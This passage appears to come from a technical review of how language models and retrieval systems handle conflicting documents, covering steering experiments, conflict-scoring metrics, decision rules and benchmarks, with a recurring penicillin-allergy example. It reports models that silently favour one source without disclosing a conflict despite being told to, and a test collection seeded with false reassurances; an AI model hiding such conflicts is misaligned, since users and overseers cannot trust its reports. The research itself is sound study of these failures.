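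Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, studied how models silently choose between conflicting documents. They gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, 1,500 questions, each with two documents that supported incompatible answers. The prompt told the model to point out any conflict, and it did so in 529 cases (35.3%). It left the question open in 336 of these and favoured one document in the other 193. In 707 cases it gave one side's answer without mentioning the conflict. The length limit cut off another 181 responses, so the true disclosure rate may be somewhat higher. When the prompt didn't ask the model to report disagreements, the disclosure rate was 10.9%.

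They then looked for signs of the choice inside the model, which represents text at each of its 24 layers as long lists of numbers.

1. They averaged these numbers over answers that followed the first document, and separately over answers that followed the second.
2. They subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that points from one choice towards the other.
3. They measured how far the numbers for new answers lay along this direction.

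At layer 13, an answer based on the second document scored higher than one based on the first in 99% of random pairings. This held when the researchers swapped the order of the documents. Adding the direction to the model's internal state, a technique called steering, could also change its choice. In a test on 100 questions, steering toward the second document raised the share of answers based on it from 51.5% to 74.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%.

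The signal for disclosure was separate from the signal for the choice of source. It was clearest at layer 17, just before the response began, while the source signal was clearest as the model wrote the answer. The disclosure signal was also weaker, and ranked only 77% of random pairings correctly.

Steering could restore some of the missing disclosures. Assefa and Cho tested this on 109 questions that the model apparently couldn't answer without the documents and on which it had ignored the instruction to report conflicts. Steering along the disclosure direction made it report the conflict for up to 29 of them. Adding a second direction, which discouraged it from settling on one side, raised this to 46. In one example, the model had answered that the first Pokémon game came out in 1989. After steering, it reported that one document gave 1996 and the other 1989, and that the documents alone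 could not settle the question.

All 109 questions had conflicting documents, so the test doesn't show whether steering would also make the model report conflicts that don't exist. A second small model, Gemma 3 1B, had similar internal signals, but Assefa and Cho didn't show that steering could make it disclose conflicts. Larger models may work differently.

They suggest flagging an answer as contested if the internal signal shows a strong choice between conflicting documents but its text doesn't mention the conflict. This requires access to the model's internal state, which customers of commercial chatbots don't have. A hospital could instead use a separate program to find conflicts in the documents, then check whether the answer mentions them.

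### Acknowledging a contradiction without acting on it

A model can tell the user that sources disagree and still give bad advice. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models in six invented four-turn conversations about health, finance, technology and the environment. In one, the user asks about the benefits of vitamin D, then whether high doses are safe without a doctor. The user then points out that the sources contradict each other and asks which are right, and finally asks what dose to take.

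At each turn, a search gave the model five more documents. The researchers had put false reassurances into 30% of the collection, such as a claim that the World Health Organization had confirmed complete safety. They searched the third answer for words that acknowledge a contradiction and had another language model judge whether the fourth answer gave dangerous advice.

They also tried a prompt that told the model to express uncertainty when the evidence was contradictory, instead of giving a definite answer:

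| Model | Acknowledged the contradiction: ordinary prompt | Acknowledged the contradiction: uncertainty prompt | Dangerous advice: ordinary prompt | Dangerous advice: uncertainty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 70% | 18% | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 92% | 39% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 87% | 67% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43% | 92% | 94% | 87% |

The prompt made every model acknowledge contradictions much more often. With it, dangerous advice fell by 48% in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 7% in Qwen2.5-32B and 5% in Mistral-7B, and it rose by 20% in Llama-3-8B. Developers therefore can't assume a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

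Acknowledging the contradiction also didn't predict safe advice within any of the four smallest models. When people labelled a sample of the conversations, the rate of dangerous advice differed by at most 2.2 percentage points depending on whether the model had acknowledged the contradiction.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of dangerous advice rose with size, from 55% in the smallest model to 67%, 87% and 94% in the larger ones. The rate of acknowledgement stayed between 43% and 51%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 11 points to 51. Part of the last increase may come from the researchers' use of a different judge for the largest model. On the same sample of responses, that judge rated 55% as dangerous, while the usual judge rated 41% as dangerous.

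The study's main weakness is its three automatic judges, which often wrongly classified discussions of risks as dangerous advice. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with people was only 0.12 to 0.38, compared with 0.66 between two people. People rated just 15% of the sample used for this comparison as dangerous. The measure of acknowledgement is also rough, because the word "however" alone triggered 41–68% of the positive results. A limit of 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words, may also have cut off some of the open models' warnings.

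Yu and colleagues therefore call their work a qualitative diagnosis rather than a precise measurement. Their percentages are best read as rough comparisons. The models are small or old, and GPT-4o almost never gave dangerous advice with the ordinary prompt.

Some evidence suggests a similar gap in newer models. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested whether models keep to a user's constraints while they develop ideas over several turns. Under pressure, GPT-5.4 broke constraints it could still recall in 7.9% of conversations according to one judge and 42.1% according to another. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 75.0% and 98.7%. Both judges found the problem in both models, but their estimates of how common it is differ.

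### Measuring unacknowledged conflict

ConflictScore, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, measures how much of an answer ignores disagreement among its sources. Once it has found the conflicting claims, as described earlier, it gives the whole answer two scores:

- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that are in conflict.
- ConflictScore-Ratio is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over all claims.

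Lower scores are better. In one example, four of an answer's six claims were in conflict, so its count score was 0.67, and its ratio score was 0.38.

Acknowledging the disagreement can lower an answer's score, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. "The patient is not allergic" has a count score of 1, since the test supports it and the letter contradicts it. "A 2009 letter lists an allergy, but a 2023 test found none" scores 0, because each document supports half of it. But if the program splits that sentence into "the patient is allergic" and "the patient is not allergic", each claim is supported by one document and contradicted by the other, and the score returns to 1.

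This may explain why prompts for balance barely helped in one test. Liu and colleagues had each of three models write 100 short reports from conflicting web pages. GPT-5.4-mini's count score was 0.51 with a plain prompt and 0.50 with detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and note conflicts. Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.54 to 0.56. The detailed instructions may have produced more sentences of the form "A reports X; B reports Y", which the program can split into contested claims.

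The score was more useful as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the researchers showed models the conflicts in their first answers and let them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the researchers only asked it to use evidence carefully. On the questions with conflicts, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1-mini gained only one percentage point. In one failure, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several documents stated that chewing was illegal too.

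ConflictScore treats all sources as equally good, so it can reward false balance. An answer that gave a fringe website the same standing as a medical textbook could score better than one that rejected the website. ConflictScore also doesn't measure whether a recommendation makes sense given the conflict.

### Tying the recommendation to the uncertainty

A developer can check the recommendation separately from the explanation:

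1. Calculate the action from the stated figures. With the harm scores used earlier, penicillin is the better drug only if the chance of an allergy is below 4.8%. A report that gives 11% and recommends penicillin contradicts itself, and a simple program can block it.
2. Change the evidence and see whether the advice changes. A second negative test should switch the advice to penicillin, but a different blood group should not.
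3. Assume that the less likely claim is true, and check whether the recommended action would still be acceptable.
4. Have a judge grade the recommendation without seeing the caveats around it, so that they can't affect the grade.
5. Put the disagreement next to the recommendation, where neither a person nor a model is likely to overlook it.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first check. Ten models received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. Under Chow's rule, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10 points, or at least 99% confident when the penalty is 100 points.

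The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, Gemini 3 Flash's decisions matched its stated confidence only 40% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more, and GPT-5-mini's matched 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. When a program applied Chow's rule to the stated confidence instead, all ten models lost fewer points.

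But every model's average score was still below zero, so each would have done better to abstain from every question. The program depended on the confidence figures, which were much too high. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than whether the answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models tested. These findings are consistent if models abstain more when they are less confident but don't become more cautious when the penalty for mistakes is larger. For the patient, the program should therefore use the 11% calculated from the sources' reliability rather than the model's stated confidence.

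*RxEval* (2026) supports the fifth check. In 137 cases, two Gemini models had chosen a drug that was on the patient's allergy list. When the researchers repeated the list at the end of the prompt, the models avoided such drugs in 117 of them. Some of the errors might have disappeared in an ordinary rerun, but the result suggests the models had mostly overlooked the list. For this patient, the reminder should include the negative test as well as the allergy, because repeating only one side can make a model favour it.

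## Choosing a response and testing the choice

The right response to a conflict depends on a few facts, such as how reliable the sources are and how much harm a delay would do. A system can check these facts in a fixed order. Several systems published in 2026 choose between responses automatically, and they beat ordinary RAG in their developers' tests. But most of those tests use artificial conflicts, which may be easier to handle than real ones.

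### Six questions in order

1. Does the conflict affect the decision? If every version of the facts leads to the same action, the system can act and leave the conflict in place.
2. What kind of conflict is it? Outdated claims and disputes about values, for example, need different responses.
3. Does the system know how reliable the sources are, and do they make their mistakes independently? If so, it can calculate a probability for each claim.
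4. Could somebody have tampered with the data? The reliability figures describe honest mistakes, so they don't apply to an altered record.
5. How much harm would each mistake do, and how much would a delay do?
6. Can the system get more evidence that might change the decision?

The answer to the first question can make the others unnecessary. The sixth comes last because the value of new evidence depends on the probabilities and the harms. Whichever response it chooses, the system should report any disagreement that could change what the reader does.

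| Condition | Response it favours | Sign that it was the wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict doesn't affect the decision. | Leave it in place and reason without the disputed claims. | A later decision depends on one of those claims. |
| The claims can all be right. | Combine them. | The combined answer contradicts itself. |
| The facts have changed. | Mark the old claim as replaced, and withdraw whatever depended on it. | A reliable new observation supports the old claim. |
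| The sources disagree about values. | Describe each side. | The dispute turns out to concern a settled fact. |
| The reliabilities are known and the errors are independent. | Weigh the sources. | The sources do worse than expected on questions with known answers, or share an origin. |
| Somebody may have tampered with the data. | Limit each document's influence and check the originals. | Changing one document still reverses the answer. |
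| One action does little harm in any version of the facts. | Take it without settling the facts. | Its small losses add up over many cases. |
| Delay does little harm, and new evidence could change the decision. | Wait and get the evidence. | The new evidence almost never changes a decision. |

### The allergy case with one fact changed at a time

The allergy doesn't affect tonight's transfusion, but it does affect the choice of antibiotic. Penicillin is the better drug only if the chance of an allergy is below 4.8%, and the estimates so far range from 1% to 11%. The entries fit several kinds of conflict, so the system shouldn't assume just one. The letter and the test have known reliabilities and the summary is a copy, so the estimate is 11% if allergies don't fade. If the hospital's log shows no unexplained edits, the system should recommend waiting for a decisive test. On the harm scores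 used earlier, waiting scores 3, which is less than the expected harm of giving either drug today.

Changing one fact can change the response:

| Changed fact | What follows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No further test is available. | Penicillin has an expected harm of 10.9 and the alternative 4.5. | Give the alternative. |
| The infection is severe, and waiting has a harm score of 20. | The alternative's 4.5 is now the lowest. | Give the alternative now and test later. |
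| Nobody did the 2023 test. | The chance of an allergy is 70%, so the alternative has an expected harm of only 1.5. | Give the alternative now. |
| Somebody may have altered the test result. | The 95% no longer applies. | Compare it with the laboratory's own copy. |
| The sources are opinions: two specialists accept the 11% but disagree about which risk is worth taking. | Neither has made a factual mistake. | Describe both views and ask the patient. |

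Without the 2023 test, the record would contain no contradiction, and waiting would not be worthwhile. That test makes a second test more valuable because it brings the chance of an allergy closer to the point where the choice of drug would change.

The specialists can disagree even if both calculate correctly. Suppose one scores an allergic reaction at 100 and the other at 30. If they have to choose a drug today, the first prefers the alternative (4.5 against 10.9) and the second prefers penicillin (3.3 against 4.5). Finding out which specialist is right more often about allergies would not settle their disagreement.

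### Rules that link an inconsistency to an action

Hunter and Nuseibeh's rules of the form "inconsistency implies action" let a program respond automatically. Each rule names a conflict, adds conditions about its likely cause and its history, and prescribes an action. One of their examples works like this:

1. Two sets of data contradict each other.
2. The likely cause is a typing error.
3. The program did not find this problem at either of the last two time steps.
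4. At the next step, the program therefore shows the user the suspect data and asks about a spelling problem.

The third condition keeps the program from repeating the same question. A hospital could use a similar condition to avoid sending a doctor the same allergy alert every hour.

A conflict's history can also lead to a stronger action. In the wine warehouse example, if a conflict between two staff members has persisted since the previous time step, the program calls for a decision based on seniority. This rule is easy to apply, but a senior manager may know less than the wine taster about how long a Bordeaux will keep.

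Hunter and Nuseibeh distinguish four kinds of action. For the patient's file, they might look like this:

- Ignore the inconsistency, for example if two entries spell the patient's middle name differently.
- Circumvent it, by using only the laboratory report to find the blood group.
- Remove it, by correcting a date that somebody copied wrongly from the letter.
- Ameliorate it, which means improving the situation without resolving it, for example by asking the doctor what "allergic" meant in 2009.

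Only removal requires the program to know which claim is wrong. Hunter and Nuseibeh think programs often can't restore consistency without human help. Removing a claim too early can also do harm. If the hospital deleted the letter and later found that the test belonged to another patient, the file would no longer contain the original warning.

Balzer proposed attaching "pollution markers" to inconsistent data. A marker alerts people who can resolve the problem and keeps the data away from programs that can't handle it. If a patient's records disagree about an allergy, a hospital could show doctors both entries while stopping an automatic prescribing program from treating either as settled.

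Hunter and Nuseibeh concede that deciding which action suits which inconsistency is still difficult. Their rules can carry out a good policy consistently, but only after someone supplies it.

### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

*ARCagent* (2026) describes a clinical question-answering system that relies on fixed rules. Its developers listed four topics on which medical guidelines disagree, along with phrases users might use to ask about them. When a question contains one of these phrases, the program looks up the position of each guideline it has fetched. If the positions differ, it tells the language model to attribute both sides. If they agree, it adds a note that there is a consensus. For other questions, it ranks passages marked as disputed lower, which reduces needless warnings.

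Developers can inspect and test such rules, and the same input always triggers the same action. Models are less predictable. When Khatri and colleagues sent the same requests twice, the decision models classified the kind of conflict differently on up to 9.4% of queries. Shuffling the search results changed the classification on 5–42% of queries, depending on the model.

The main argument for letting a model decide is that developers can't list every conflict in advance. ARCagent's list wouldn't include a new dispute between guidelines, and a user might phrase an old one in an unexpected way. A language model can detect that two passages are about different patients even if nobody wrote a rule for it.

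Pham Van and Tran's proof that no fixed rule works best everywhere may seem to favour the model's judgement too. But their proof concerns rules that ignore π, the share of documents that are right. A written rule can include π, and their own system has one. It estimates the probability that each possible answer is right, using training data in which a share π₀ of documents were right. For answers based on a document, it then adjusts the log-odds:

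new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of π − log-odds of π₀.

The system gives an answer only if its probability of being correct is above 50%. Suppose that probability is 40% when a quarter of documents are right, so the system withholds the answer. If 60% of documents are right where the hospital uses the system, the probability rises to 75% and the system would give the answer.

On the development questions, this system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B and 35.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The best existing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5, respectively. But the system depends on the model's prior knowledge. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, it scored 2.0 with Qwen, compared with 11.4 for a plain prompt.

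A sensible compromise is to let models read the documents and estimate probabilities, and let a program apply the rule for acting on those probabilities. The system can also pass uncertain cases to a stronger model. Khatri and colleagues sent the quarter of queries on which each decision model was least confident to Gemini 3.8 Flash. For 8 of the 11 models, the combination's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of Gemini alone, and it cost 25–37% as much. This works only if a model is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low. For GPT-6 Luna Decisions, choosing the queries by confidence gave 67.0% accuracy, no better than the 67.2% expected from choosing them at random.

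### ConflictRAG

ConflictRAG, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, sorts conflicts between documents into three kinds. For a difference of opinion, it presents every view with its source. For a change over time, it prefers the latest source and mentions the change. For a factual contradiction, it ranks the documents:

1. A language model scores each document from 0 to 1 for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents.
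2. The program gives more weight to criteria on which the documents differ more. If all the documents are equally relevant, relevance gets no weight.
3. It ranks highest the document that is closest to the best scores and furthest from the worst.

On 200 factual conflicts, this method chose the same source as people did in 82.7% of cases, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly and 71.2% with equal weights. But a criterion can vary greatly between documents without showing which one is right. The consistency score can also favour a wrong majority, although removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.1%.

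Wang and colleagues compared the whole system with six others, all using GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers for ConflictRAG and three of the six:

| System | ConflictQA | NQ-Conflict | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.2 | 53.4 | 46.8 |
| A filter that keeps only compatible documents | 57.8 | 61.5 | 55.1 |
| One prompt that detects, classifies and resolves conflicts | 63.1 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
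| ConflictRAG | 68.9 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

The language model that graded the answers seems to have slightly favoured ConflictRAG's format. Removing ConflictRAG's notes about conflicts lowered its scores by 2.2–2.5 points, but it still led the single prompt by at least 3 points. On NQ-Conflict, accuracy fell to 54.8% without detection and 58.2% without the methods for resolving conflicts. Leaving out the notes to the user lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, but the transparency score fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. A developer who measured only accuracy might therefore drop these notes.

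### Transparent Conflict Resolution

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) presents Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR), a method for handling conflicts between a document and the model's trained memory. TCR calculates three numbers rather than sorting conflicts into kinds: how closely the document matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the document is, and how likely the model is to be able to answer unaided. A small trained component turns these numbers into extra input for the model.

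With Llama-3-8B and one Google result per question, TCR answered 54.8% of questions correctly, compared with 51.2% for the best of the three rival methods. The model switched to the document's answer in about 42% of cases when its estimated ability to answer unaided was below 0.3, but in only 4% when that estimate was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting the model's memory when the estimate is above 0.7. This is risky when facts have changed, because a model may be very confident of an answer that has become outdated since its training.

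One of the main results is unclear. The abstract reports a 29.3-percentage-point drop with TCR in how often misleading documents overrode the model. But the results table gives 19.5 for a plain prompt and 61.9 for TCR, and marks lower values as better. That marking may be the wrong way round.

A later test by Pham Van and Tran was also less favourable to TCR, which scored 17.0 on their questions, compared with 27.5 for the same Llama model with a plain prompt. They were promoting a rival method, and only a quarter of their questions came with documents that were simply right, so this doesn't show that TCR does worse in general.

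Ye and colleagues also provide a useful formula for any system that detects a problem and then responds to it. Let ρ be the share of questions with bad documents, α the share of those that the detector misses, and γ the share of other questions that it wrongly flags. Let ε be the normal error rate, β the error rate after an alarm, and ζ the error rate after a miss. The increase in errors over the normal rate is

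ρα(ζ − ε) + ρ(1 − α)(β − ε) + (1 − ρ)γ(β − ε).

Suppose 30% of questions have bad documents, and the detector misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other questions. If the error rate is 10% normally, 15% after an alarm and 80% after a miss, then misses add 4.2 percentage points to the overall error rate, correct alarms add 1.2 and false alarms add 0.2. Misses cause about three quarters of the extra errors in this example, so better detection would help most.

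### EvidentialRAG

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses uncertainty to choose the response. A small model reads each of five passages and divides a belief mass of 1 between the possible answers and "don't know". The program then combines the masses from all five passages with a variant of Dempster's rule. When claims contradict each other, the variant moves 60% of the product of their masses to "don't know" and shares the rest among the answers, whereas the original rule discards the whole product.

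If the final mass on "don't know" is below 0.35, the system answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains the disagreement, and from 0.65 it abstains. The table gives percentages for questions with unreliable or contradictory documents:

| System | Answers with unsupported claims | Disagreement explained without picking a side | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4 | 12.1 | 5.2 |
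| Self-RAG | 52.1 | 28.4 | 18.4 |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3 | 35.2 | 25.1 |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8 | 51.2 | 39.2 |

With Dempster's original rule, 45.6% of EvidentialRAG's answers contained unsupported claims. The system abstained on 5.2% of ordinary questions that require several documents, compared with 12.5% for Corrective RAG, so it didn't become too cautious on them. The limits of 0.35 and 0.65 may not be the best. Raising them to 0.50 and 0.80 reduced unsupported claims to 32.1% and abstentions to 28.4%, though the system also explained slightly fewer disagreements. Unlike an expected-cost rule, neither pair of limits takes into account the harm of a mistake.

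Hossain and colleagues treat all passages as equally reliable, which would cause trouble with the patient's file. Suppose the system assigns 0.8 to each document's claim and 0.2 to "don't know". Combining the letter with the test raises "don't know" to 0.42, so the system explains the disagreement. Adding the copied summary lowers "don't know" to 0.22, and the system answers directly that the patient is allergic. But if the system combines the letter with the summary first and adds the test last, "don't know" ends at 0.47 and the system explains the disagreement again. A developer who used this method would have to remove copies first and check whether the order of the documents changes the response.

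### The limits of inserted conflicts

Researchers often insert conflicts into documents so they know which claim is false. GPT-4o inserted the conflicts in NQ-Conflict, and people who checked 100 examples judged 91% of them valid. GPT-4o also graded the answers. TCR's training data combined data from Wikidata, a public database, with false statements written by GPT-4o. The RAGStress benchmark has a similar weakness.

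A detector can learn patterns specific to the model that wrote the false claims. ConflictRAG's small classifier correctly identified the type of conflict for 74.3% of document pairs in NQ-Conflict but only 65.7% in AmbigQA, where the questions are naturally ambiguous. ConflictQA's creators constructed its opposing accounts, although Wang and colleagues also classify that dataset as natural. AmbigQA is therefore the best of the three datasets for predicting how ConflictRAG would perform on real documents.

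These tests also contain far more conflicts than most collections do. Suppose a detector finds 86% of conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of other questions. If 75% of questions involve a conflict, as in NQ-Conflict, 98% of its alarms are correct. If only 10% do, 66% of its alarms are correct, and a hospital would have to deal with many more false alarms than the test results would lead it to expect.

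### A test that counts both kinds of switch

The test mentioned earlier from the November 2026 review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* also has a fourth condition, in which the model must answer from a fictional document. For a patient whose file so far contains only the 2009 letter, the question "Is the patient allergic to penicillin?" could appear with:

| Condition | What the model also receives | Right response |
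|---|---|---|
| True update | A negative test result with the patient's name and date of birth | Switch to "probably not allergic". |
| Plausible false update | An equally well-written result with the same name but another date of birth | Keep relying on the letter. |
| Insufficient evidence | A note that a test took place, without the result | Point out that the result is missing. |
| Fictional document | A training exercise in which the patient has no allergy, and an instruction to answer according to the exercise | Answer "not allergic" for the exercise only. |

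Testers have to decide in advance which source should prevail in each condition, then count warranted and unwarranted switches separately. Suppose model A switches its answer for 90 of 100 true updates and 80 of 100 false ones, while model B switches for 70 of the true updates and 10 of the false ones. A test with only true updates would rank A first, but A is mainly easier to persuade. The review also recommends varying the dates, the independence of the sources and the instruction while keeping the possible answers the same. This shows whether a model responds to good evidence or to persuasive writing.

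The review only proposes this test, but Pham Van and Tran's benchmark, GRACE, uses part of the design. It presents each question with the right facts, with a necessary fact missing, with a wrong fact in place of the right one, and with both the right and wrong facts. With Qwen, methods that follow the documents or leave the choice to the model scored 64–72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. A test with only right facts would have missed this weakness. GRACE has no fictional condition, so it doesn't test whether a model follows an instruction to answer from a document the model takes to be false.

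The same approach can test a change to an existing system. The review suggests reporting the repair rate, which is the share of previously wrong answers that the change corrects, and the harm rate, which is the share of previously right answers that it spoils. Suppose a system gets 60 of 100 questions right. One change corrects 20 answers and spoils 12, and another corrects 8 and spoils none. Both raise accuracy to 68%, but the first has a harm rate of 20% and the second has a harm rate of zero. If all mistakes are equally serious, the two changes are equally good on average. If some of the 12 spoiled answers were allergy warnings that doctors had come to rely on, the hospital should choose the second change.
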